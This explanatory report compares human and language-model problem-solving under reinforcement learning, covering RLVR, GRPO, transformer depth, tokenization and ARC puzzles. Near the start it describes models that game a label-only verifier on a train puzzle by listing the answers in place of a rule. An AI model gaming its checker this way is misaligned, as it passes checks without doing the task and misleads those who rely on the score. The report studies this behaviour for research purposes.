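# Differences between human and language model problem-solving under reinforcement learning

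## How a language model answers and how reinforcement learning changes it

A large language model is a computer program that answers a question by continuing the text, one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from large amounts of human writing. Many current models have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming. It rewards a solution that passes the check, whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way, and some of the resulting solutions look quite unlike human ones.

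Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that identifies the eastbound ones. In their simplest illustration, train0 pulls a red car and goes east, while train1 pulls a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it pulls a red car. Some models instead listed the labels, stating that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. A checker that only compares labels passes both answers, although the list doesn't predict the direction of a third train. Helff and colleagues tested no people, so the claim that a person would look for the shared feature is an assumption, though a fairly safe one.

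### Writing one token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common splitting method keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole but breaks the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation. If $x$ is the question and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

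$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. If training raises the middle token's probability to 0.75 and leaves the others unchanged, the answer's probability rises to 0.54. A change at one point where the text could go several ways can therefore make a whole answer much more common.

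The probabilities initially come from pretraining. Developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token in a corpus, which can contain trillions of tokens, many of them from web pages, books and computer code. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, but when it answers a question, it has to build on its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers. In this report, the "base model" is the model just before the reinforcement learning being discussed.

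Since people wrote most of the corpus, a base model can already produce many human ways of solving problems. It can imitate a textbook derivation, a table of cases, or a program that tries every possibility.

Most models trained to solve difficult problems write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Once the model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the text it uses to generate every later token.

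### Reinforcement from a checked answer

The form of reinforcement learning that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open project on training models after pretraining. A verifier, which is a program or model that checks an attempt, returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. For school mathematics the *Tulu 3* verifier extracted the final number and compared it with the known answer. For instructions with explicit constraints, it checked whether the text satisfied them. Training then looks for parameters that maximise

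$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average of the verifier's reward $v$ over the answers the model would write. If the reward is always 1 or 0, this average is the probability that an answer passes. The second term, with strength $\beta$, penalizes the model for how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Apart from that penalty, the objective does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

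*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes text generation as the action space. The model acts by choosing tokens, much as a board game player acts by choosing moves, and it receives a single reward when the text is complete.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. One round goes as follows.

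1. The model writes a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more probable where they occurred, and the tokens of below-average rollouts less probable.

The comparison in step 3 yields a number called the advantage. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, it is

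$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a model writes eight answers to the train puzzle and the verifier only compares labels. Two answers pass and six fail, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Rollouts in the group | Reward of each | Advantage of each |
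|---|---|---|
| One that states the red-car rule | 1 | +1.73 |
| One that lists the trains by name | 1 | +1.73 |
| Six whose rules mislabel a train | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO in its basic form applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so the rule and the list receive the same advantage. One of the six failures might have contained a good idea and a slip at the end, and both would lose probability. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step of the reasoning, but it needs another model to do the scoring. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) lists this lack of guidance about where an error occurred as a main limitation of RLVR. It also notes that if all eight rollouts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO also restrains updates by limiting how much credit it gives for changing a probability in one step and by including the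 penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The list and the rule are different strategies. A strategy is a general way of solving a type of problem, such as working backwards or trying every case, and the same strategy can be written out in many different texts. The probability that a model uses a strategy is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts. GRPO makes strategies more or less common only indirectly, by raising and lowering the probabilities of particular tokens.

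*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one large training run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, for about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and the right layout, and put no constraint on the reasoning. It skipped the usual preliminary training on example solutions because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

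That score is a pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows three programming problems on which Codex, an early code-writing model, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts at the middle problem would include at least one success about 84% of the time, and a hundred attempts at the hardest would do so about 39% of the time. Across a set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 72.3% with a hundred.

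In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. The Codex researchers instead drew $n = 200$ samples for each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The subtracted fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. The measure matters for reinforcement learning because a model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@100 can already write a correct answer but seldom does.

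### How people learn from practice

People learn mathematics from far fewer than five million marked attempts. The best comparisons of learning speed come from video games, where researchers can give people and programs the same unfamiliar task. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reported that people grasp the basics of a new Atari game within a few minutes, and faster still after watching an expert, while the reinforcement learning programs of that time needed hours of play to do reliably better than chance. It attributed the difference to people working out what the objects are and how they interact. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) gave that explanation some support. Its program, which forms and tests theories of a game, learned 90 games about as efficiently as people do.

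People also learn from what others tell them. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, gave 120 participants 15 lives to complete four levels of a new game. Some learned only from their own experience, and others read advice from an earlier player. The advice helped players avoid risky moves and make key discoveries sooner.

A language model can learn quickly from the text in its input, even where learning by parameter updates is slow. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared records of 32 adults learning games in 60-second levels with eight reasoning models playing the same games. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so they could learn only from the record of play in their input. They needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while two programs that learned by adjusting parameters needed orders of magnitude more.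 However, the models' instructions included hints about how such games work, and the best model solved 65% of its levels against 75% for people, under somewhat different rules for moving on.

After a failure, a person can ask what went wrong and change that one thing. GRPO adjusts the model using only the reward. A model can write a reflection on its failure and read it before the next attempt, but this does not always help. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 text games with hidden rules, over five or ten episodes and without parameter updates. Kimi K3 averaged a normalised score of 48.0 when it reread the full record of earlier episodes and 40.4 when it read its own written lessons. Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same with both methods.

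In the same games, good human players seemed to vary their approach more than the models did. In games that stayed the same from one episode to the next, the similarity between consecutive sequences of actions was 0.54 for the top three people in each game and 0.66 for the models. After a worse episode, those people set a personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. The comparison favors people somewhat, because Li and colleagues picked the top three by peak score from 21 to 30 students per game and did not select the models' runs in the same way.

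In a game that required patient testing and calculation, some people tested less in later episodes or stopped altogether. Li and colleagues suggest that the effort involved may partly explain their lower scores. Boredom probably matters too, though it is harder to measure. Someone who faces ten thousand cases has a strong reason to look for a rule before starting, but a model in training has no such reason unless the reward or a limit on length provides one.

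### Three sources of difference

When a model and a person solve a problem differently, the reinforcement learning is only one possible cause.

Generating text token by token affects how a language model solves problems even before anyone has chosen a reward. Some operations are easier than others for a model that must write out its work in sequence, and their relative difficulty is unlikely to be the same for a person working with a pencil. Researchers can look for this effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the length of a problem or how it is written.

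The text used in pretraining determines which solutions the model is likely to try. Reinforcement learning cannot have created a habit that the base model already had, so the natural way to test where a habit came from is to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

The reward determines which of the attempted solutions become more common. The clearest way to isolate its effect is to train two copies of one model identically except for the verifier, as Helff and colleagues did with the train puzzles. Comparisons of finished commercial models provide weaker evidence, because the models also differ in size and pretraining text, and outsiders often have to guess how a company trained them.

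All three could contribute to a single answer. A list of ten train names takes few tokens to write, lists are common in human text, and a verifier that compares only labels gives the list full reward.

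## Computation, memory and length when every step is written out

A language model needs little computation to write a list of train names, but it may be unable to do a long calculation if it has to answer without writing anything first. Both follow from the design of the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

### A fixed number of layers for every token

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, and a small network then transforms each vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probability of each possible next token.

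The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model. Suppose they choose 60. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but if each operation in a calculation needs the result of the one before, the chain can pass through only 60 layers before the model has to write something. The model uses the same 60 layers to write a comma as to write the last digit of a long multiplication. A longer question adds positions that the model can work on in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

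A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. The software adds the token to the text, and the token enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so the calculation can continue through all 60 layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. Later positions can also read the vectors at earlier positions, but each layer reads only the output of the layer below it, so these vectors can't carry a result back to a lower layer.

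### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length, $n$. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results on where transformers fall in this classification. Four classes of problem are relevant here.

- AC⁰ contains the problems that a network of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when its depth stays fixed as the input grows. The number of gates can grow, but only as a power of $n$.
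- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as some power of $n$.

Each class contains the one before it. TC⁰ is provably larger than AC⁰. Most theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody had proved it when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026.

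Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains by writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ stands for the problems it can then solve,

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

By writing one token per step, a transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps on an input of length $n$. A Turing machine can reproduce whatever the transformer does with those $t(n)$ tokens in about $t(n)^2+n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the transformer can't solve problems that require more steps than that.

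| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input, and possibly more |
| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

Determining whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets is probably beyond the first two rows, but a number of tokens proportional to $n^2$ is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of tokens would help.

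The results assume that the numbers inside the transformer have about $\log n$ bits, enough to record a position in the text. To show what written tokens add, Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed an idealized form of attention and a slightly generalized version of the usual normalization step. The upper limits hold even without these two assumptions.

Li and colleagues, in their work on serial problems, instead fixed the precision of the numbers, which is closer to real hardware. A transformer of this kind that answers at once can solve only problems in AC⁰. It therefore can't determine whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, a problem called parity. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. With $T$ written steps, the same kind of transformer can reproduce any circuit of $T$ gates. The proof uses one token for each gate. Attention fetches the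 gate's two inputs, the small network computes its output, and the model writes that output where later steps can read it. However, the construction allows a different transformer for each input length.

These theorems are about whether suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on several tasks, including combining a sequence of shuffles of five objects. Models that answered immediately mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. In another condition, the models received the partial results as extra training targets but couldn't read them back as input. This tested whether the additional information in a worked solution was enough for the models to learn the task, and it wasn't. Only the models that worked from written partial results did the task well.

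Extra tokens need to carry intermediate results to add depth to a transformer's computation. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots before answering and did no better than when it answered directly. Blank tokens give a transformer more room for parallel work but no more depth, and *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a proof that a model with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ when given any polynomial amount of such padding. Running the same layers repeatedly before writing a token does add depth, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses designs that do this. The need to write out long calculations is therefore a property of the standard transformer and could weaken if developers adopt such a design.

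### The parity of eight bits

The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 contains five 1s, so its parity is odd. A model can work this out by writing the parity so far after each digit, with 1 for odd and 0 for even.

| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For each token, the model has to find the last running parity and the next bit, then write 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It does this small operation eight times, and the last token is the answer. With 8,000 bits, it would do the same operation for each token, but the text would be a thousand times longer.

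To answer at once, the model has to do everything in one pass. It has at least three ways to try.

- It could store the answers to all 256 strings of eight bits. For strings of 40 bits, the table would need about a trillion entries.
- It could combine the bits in pairs. The four pairs give 1, 0, 1, 1, those give 1, 0, and the last pair gives 1. That takes three rounds for eight bits and ten for 1,024, so a model with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out.
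- It could use attention to average the bits, which gives 5/8 or 0.625, and then work out whether that fraction stands for an odd count. The right answer flips at every step from 0/8 to 8/8. With 1,000 bits, neighboring counts differ by only 0.001.

The averaging method needs more precise numbers as the string grows, so with fixed precision it fails on long strings, as does every other method. If the precision can grow with $\log n$, a transformer can compute parity at any length without writing out any steps. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that this takes at least two layers and constructed a four-layer version that drops several unrealistic assumptions of earlier designs.

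A transformer may have trouble learning to compute parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, without writing out intermediate steps. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a partly correct method gains almost nothing. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derived a favorable mathematical bound for learning parity with intermediate steps and a much less favorable one for learning it without them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proved minimum lengths for the written reasoning on parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding a route through a network. Those proofs apply to an idealized transformer that attends only to the highest-scoring positions.

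A person would probably run a finger along the string thinking "odd, odd, even, odd", without needing a pencil. People can take as many silent steps as they like if they have little to remember from one step to the next.

### What is expensive for a person and what is expensive for a model

In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit of short-term memory at about four items when people can't rehearse or group them. Multiplying 47 by 86 mentally means remembering 3,760 while working out 282, and many people would rather use paper. A model's written work gives it a much larger memory, because the work stays in its input up to a maximum length, for which Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Attention can reach any of those tokens in one step, whereas a person with several hundred pages of notes has to leaf through them.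 Models do sometimes miss things in long texts, however.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's longest attempts could run to roughly 50,000 English words, which would take a person more than 30 hours to write by hand at 25 words a minute. Unlike a model, people also tire of writing, and they avoid mental effort when they can. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), Kool, McGuire and colleagues let people choose repeatedly between decks of cards that set simple tasks, and most came to prefer the deck that required less switching between tasks.

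Generating text takes computing time and money. In a standard transformer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of an answer roughly quadruples the attention computation. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the largest of their polynomial token counts would probably be impractical for a large model. Still, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* reports that some systems have written millions of tokens on a single task.

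A person can cross out a wrong line or throw the page away and ignore what was on it, but a model normally can't remove a token, so a wrong intermediate result stays in its input. The model can write that the line was wrong and continue from a corrected one, which only takes more text, but it has to notice the mistake first. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of eight steps is free of errors 92% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never is. At 99.99% per step, the longer chain is free of errors about 90% of the time. Being able to write many steps easily is therefore useful only to a model that is very reliable at each step or good at catching its own mistakes.

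People also have trouble following two lines of thought at once. Harold Pashler's review *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994) describes how people who have to make two simple decisions in quick succession usually delay the second. A company, by contrast, can run hundreds of copies of a model on the same problem. Codex could solve far more problems with a hundred attempts than with one, although someone or something had to identify the correct program. But a hundred parallel attempts of 1,000 tokens each contain no chain of reasoning longer than 1,000 tokens, unless the software passes results from one to another.

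These differences change which method is worth using. Suppose a puzzle has $N$ candidate answers, checking one takes $c$ units of work, and finding a rule that settles the puzzle takes $D$. Checking every candidate takes less work as long as $cN < D$. If a model needs a thousandth of the work a person needs to check each candidate, and both need the same amount to find the rule, the model can check up to a thousand times as many candidates before finding the rule becomes less work. In puzzles where each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of candidates, that factor of a thousand allows only about ten more choices.

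### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model, and it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Williams (2026) observed in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to type it.

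*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the shortest version passed every check and proves the same five theorems.

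Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, but deleting unused code could not remove much of it. Volunteers had already tried deleting everything the final theorems did not refer to. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report in Chinese, this removed at most about 8% of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled, so Sernau's team had to rewrite the proof. Jay also reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

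Some of the length was Alpöge's choice. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a post in which Alpöge describes deliberately going for length and adds, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end." Translating mathematics into Lean also makes it much longer, whether a person or a model had the ideas. Claude took 11 days to write a Lean version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it came to 13 million lines.

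A human author has to keep a proof short enough for referees to read. Lean's checker accepts a correct proof of any length, and Claude could write millions of lines before anyone had worked out which were needed. The episode is good evidence that a model can easily write long proofs, but we can learn little from it about the kind of thinking behind the proof.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations. Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. Claude then proposed a chain of theta lifts, a construction from number theory, whose length was the square root of the length of the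 sum under study. Claude's proposal addressed the structure of the problem rather than checking cases.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute force of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching more deeply than a person could. Zador mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures of the five. Zador isn't a mathematician, and he generated the map automatically. The comparison with Deep Blue also depends on how many dead ends came before the proof, which the breadth of the finished proof doesn't show.

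Nobody yet knows how short a version for human readers could be. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), from early December, gives a short derivation but omits the proof of a central arithmetic bound. A 265-page draft guide by Rubinstein reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them. The episode also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because an expert guided the search and chose to publish the long version.

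### What changes when a model can run code

Many models can write a program, have separate software run it, and read the output as part of their input. If a file holds a million bits, a one-line program, `sum(bits) % 2`, computes their parity. The computer does the million additions in order and returns one digit. The model only has to write the program, which can be short even when the calculation is very long. For any calculation the model can express as code, this removes the limit on serial steps and most of the errors that build up over a long written chain.

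The model still has to get the data into the program. If the million bits appear only in the conversation, it may have to copy them out token by token, with a chance of error at each one. It also has to choose the right calculation, and it writes the program under the same limits as any other text. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Some steps, such as judging whether an explanation would make sense to a beginner, are hard to turn into code.

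Faster checking doesn't overcome exponential growth. A puzzle with 80 yes-or-no choices has about $10^{24}$ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would take around 38 million years. For smaller puzzles, code makes listing cases even more attractive, since a loop over ten million cases takes no more tokens to write than a loop over ten.

People also check more cases when computers make checking easier. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand configurations. The theorem covers infinitely many maps, so they first needed an argument that reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations, and checking maps one by one could not have produced that argument.

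## How the encoding of a problem affects the solution found

Someone who sees a drawing of a maze will probably solve it differently from someone who gets a list of its walls, even though the problem is the same. Language models receive problems in a different form than people do, because software first converts each problem into tokens or, for an image, into vectors. This conversion makes some features of the problem easy to use and others hard to find.

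### Letters and digits inside tokens

In "Leiden is beautiful in summer", the word "summer" is a single token, and the vector the model receives for it doesn't list the letters. A person can read the double m off the page, while a model can learn about it from training text that includes dictionaries, rhymes and people spelling words out. If the model spells the word correctly as "s-u-m-m-e-r", it can then work with a separate token for each letter.

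The way numbers are split into tokens can make arithmetic harder for a language model. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give every digit its own token, and others take up to three digits at a time from the left. The second kind splits 12345 into "123" and "45" but keeps 678 whole. A person adding these numbers lines up the last digits, but the model has to work out that "123" means 123 hundreds while "678" means 678 units. Writing the first number as 12,345 makes the groups line up and probably makes the sum easier.

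Word puzzles are a natural test of the effect of hidden letters. In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, players make words from seven letters, and every word must include one required letter. With A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W required, "wagon" is valid and "along" isn't. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 58 of these puzzles to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models, in 39 combinations of model and settings. They compared the results with records of 10,000 human solvers per puzzle.

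No model's final list contained a word with a forbidden letter. The models' main weakness was finding words. GPT-5-mini found 68% of the valid words at its best setting, and the largest Qwen3 model found 23%. Some of the words they missed were very common. About 91% of people found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time, and "papa" and "illicit" showed the same pattern. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the human solvers could use hints and 30 of the 39 combinations used Qwen3 models, which found few words of any kind. The average four-letter word was missing from nearly three quarters of the models' lists.

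Longer words were harder for the models, and longer words usually have more tokens, so Tuck and Verma separated the effects of length and token count. Among the Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer, the number of tokens didn't help predict difficulty once they controlled for the number of letters (a partial correlation of −0.004). Splitting a word into more tokens therefore doesn't seem to make it harder to find. This is weaker evidence on whether tokenization obscures a word's letters, since they are all obscured even when the word is a single token. Tuck and Verma suspect that the models tend to produce probable sequences of text and miss words with unusual spellings, but they didn't test this.

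Reasoning before answering raised Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score from 0.36 to 0.68, although its lists became about a fifth shorter. The F1 score combines the share of all valid words that the model found with the share of its listed words that were valid.

### Probable and improbable answers

Ciphers are a more direct test of whether models favor probable text. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding a message takes the same steps whether or not it makes sense. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It decoded 92% of messages correctly when the original message was very probable text and 47% when it was very improbable.

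The same pattern appeared when o1-preview decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped certain words with the ones before them. It also tended to write more tokens when the right answer was improbable, so these cases were harder for it even when it answered correctly.

The same researchers had predicted the effect in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Their idea was that a model uses the probability of the text to settle any doubt about the right output. Bayes' rule describes this kind of reasoning:

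$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \;\propto\; P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model's decoding favors a rare word over a common one by four to one, but the common word is 20 times as probable in ordinary text. Together, these factors favor the common word by five to one. If the model decodes every letter with near certainty, the words' probabilities in ordinary text hardly matter. *Embers of Autoregression* doesn't claim that models calculate these two factors. It predicted that the probability of the question would have a smaller effect than the probability of the answer, and should matter only when the task needs knowledge about that particular input.

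How common a task is also affects how well models do it. Shift ciphers on the internet often use a shift of 13 and rarely use 12, although both follow the same procedure. Earlier models did much worse on the rare versions of several tasks. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview did about equally well on both versions until they made the tasks harder. With less probable messages, it decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12. It formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

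*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a related pattern in GPT-4o, a model without this kind of reasoning training. GPT-4o handled ciphers better with English words than with nonsense words, even at a shift of 3, the most common shift online. The paper suggests that the model had memorized the encrypted forms of ordinary words. Memorization and a preference for probable text could both contribute to the difference, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

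Training a model to reason therefore seems to reduce these effects but not remove them. Like other comparisons of finished commercial models, this one can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The 45-point gap for o1-preview also isn't a reliable guide to the size of the effect in current models, because that model is more than two years old. A model that can run code can avoid most of the problem by writing a short decoding program, which treats every letter alike.

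### Pictures written as rows of numbers

Most of the evidence on visual puzzles comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People look at the colors, but models usually receive a digit for each cell, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and so on. A vertical blue line on a black background might look like this:

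```
0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
```

A person looking at the picture recognizes the vertical line at once. In the text, a horizontal line would be a run of 1s, but this line has four 0s between each 1 and the next, and would have 29 in a grid 30 cells wide. Attention can connect cells that far apart, but the model has to determine which ones line up.

Writing the colors as digits also gives them numerical properties they don't have in the picture, such as green (3) being larger than red (2). A model can sort the colors, find the highest or check whether one is even, which a person looking at the grid would have no reason to try.

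### The ConceptARC comparison

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models rely on such features. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly simple puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the puzzles both as digits and as images, and were asked for the new grid and the rule in words. The human data came from a 2023 study in which online participants saw images, drew their answers and wrote their rules.

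These are the percentages of correct grids on the first attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

With grids encoded as digits, o3 did slightly better than people, but with grids encoded as images, all three models did far worse. Formatting errors also lowered some scores. Claude Sonnet 4's score on digits without Python rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong text format are accepted, while o3's stays the same.

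The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups: those that used the intended concept, those that fitted all the examples but used an unintended pattern, and those that didn't fit the examples. About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers on digits came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, the figure was about 7%.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and a participant described it in almost those words. Gemini's rule was to find all the connected shapes, sort them by size, use the color code to break ties and remove the first two. This rule fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude listed the colors that appeared least often, sorted them by code and took the second smallest, which happened to be the right answer.

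Many of the errors also came from unintended rules. About 52% of o3's wrong answers on digits came with a rule that fitted all the examples but not the new grid. People more often mentioned objects and shapes in their rules, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

When the puzzles were images, the accuracy of the models' output grids understated how well they found rules. With access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. About half of its answers to image puzzles contained a perceptual error, such as a wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object.

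A major limitation of the comparison is that people never saw the puzzles as rows of digits. If they had, they might also have sorted by color code. The result therefore shows that models given digits use different rules from people shown pictures, but not how much of the difference comes from the digits.

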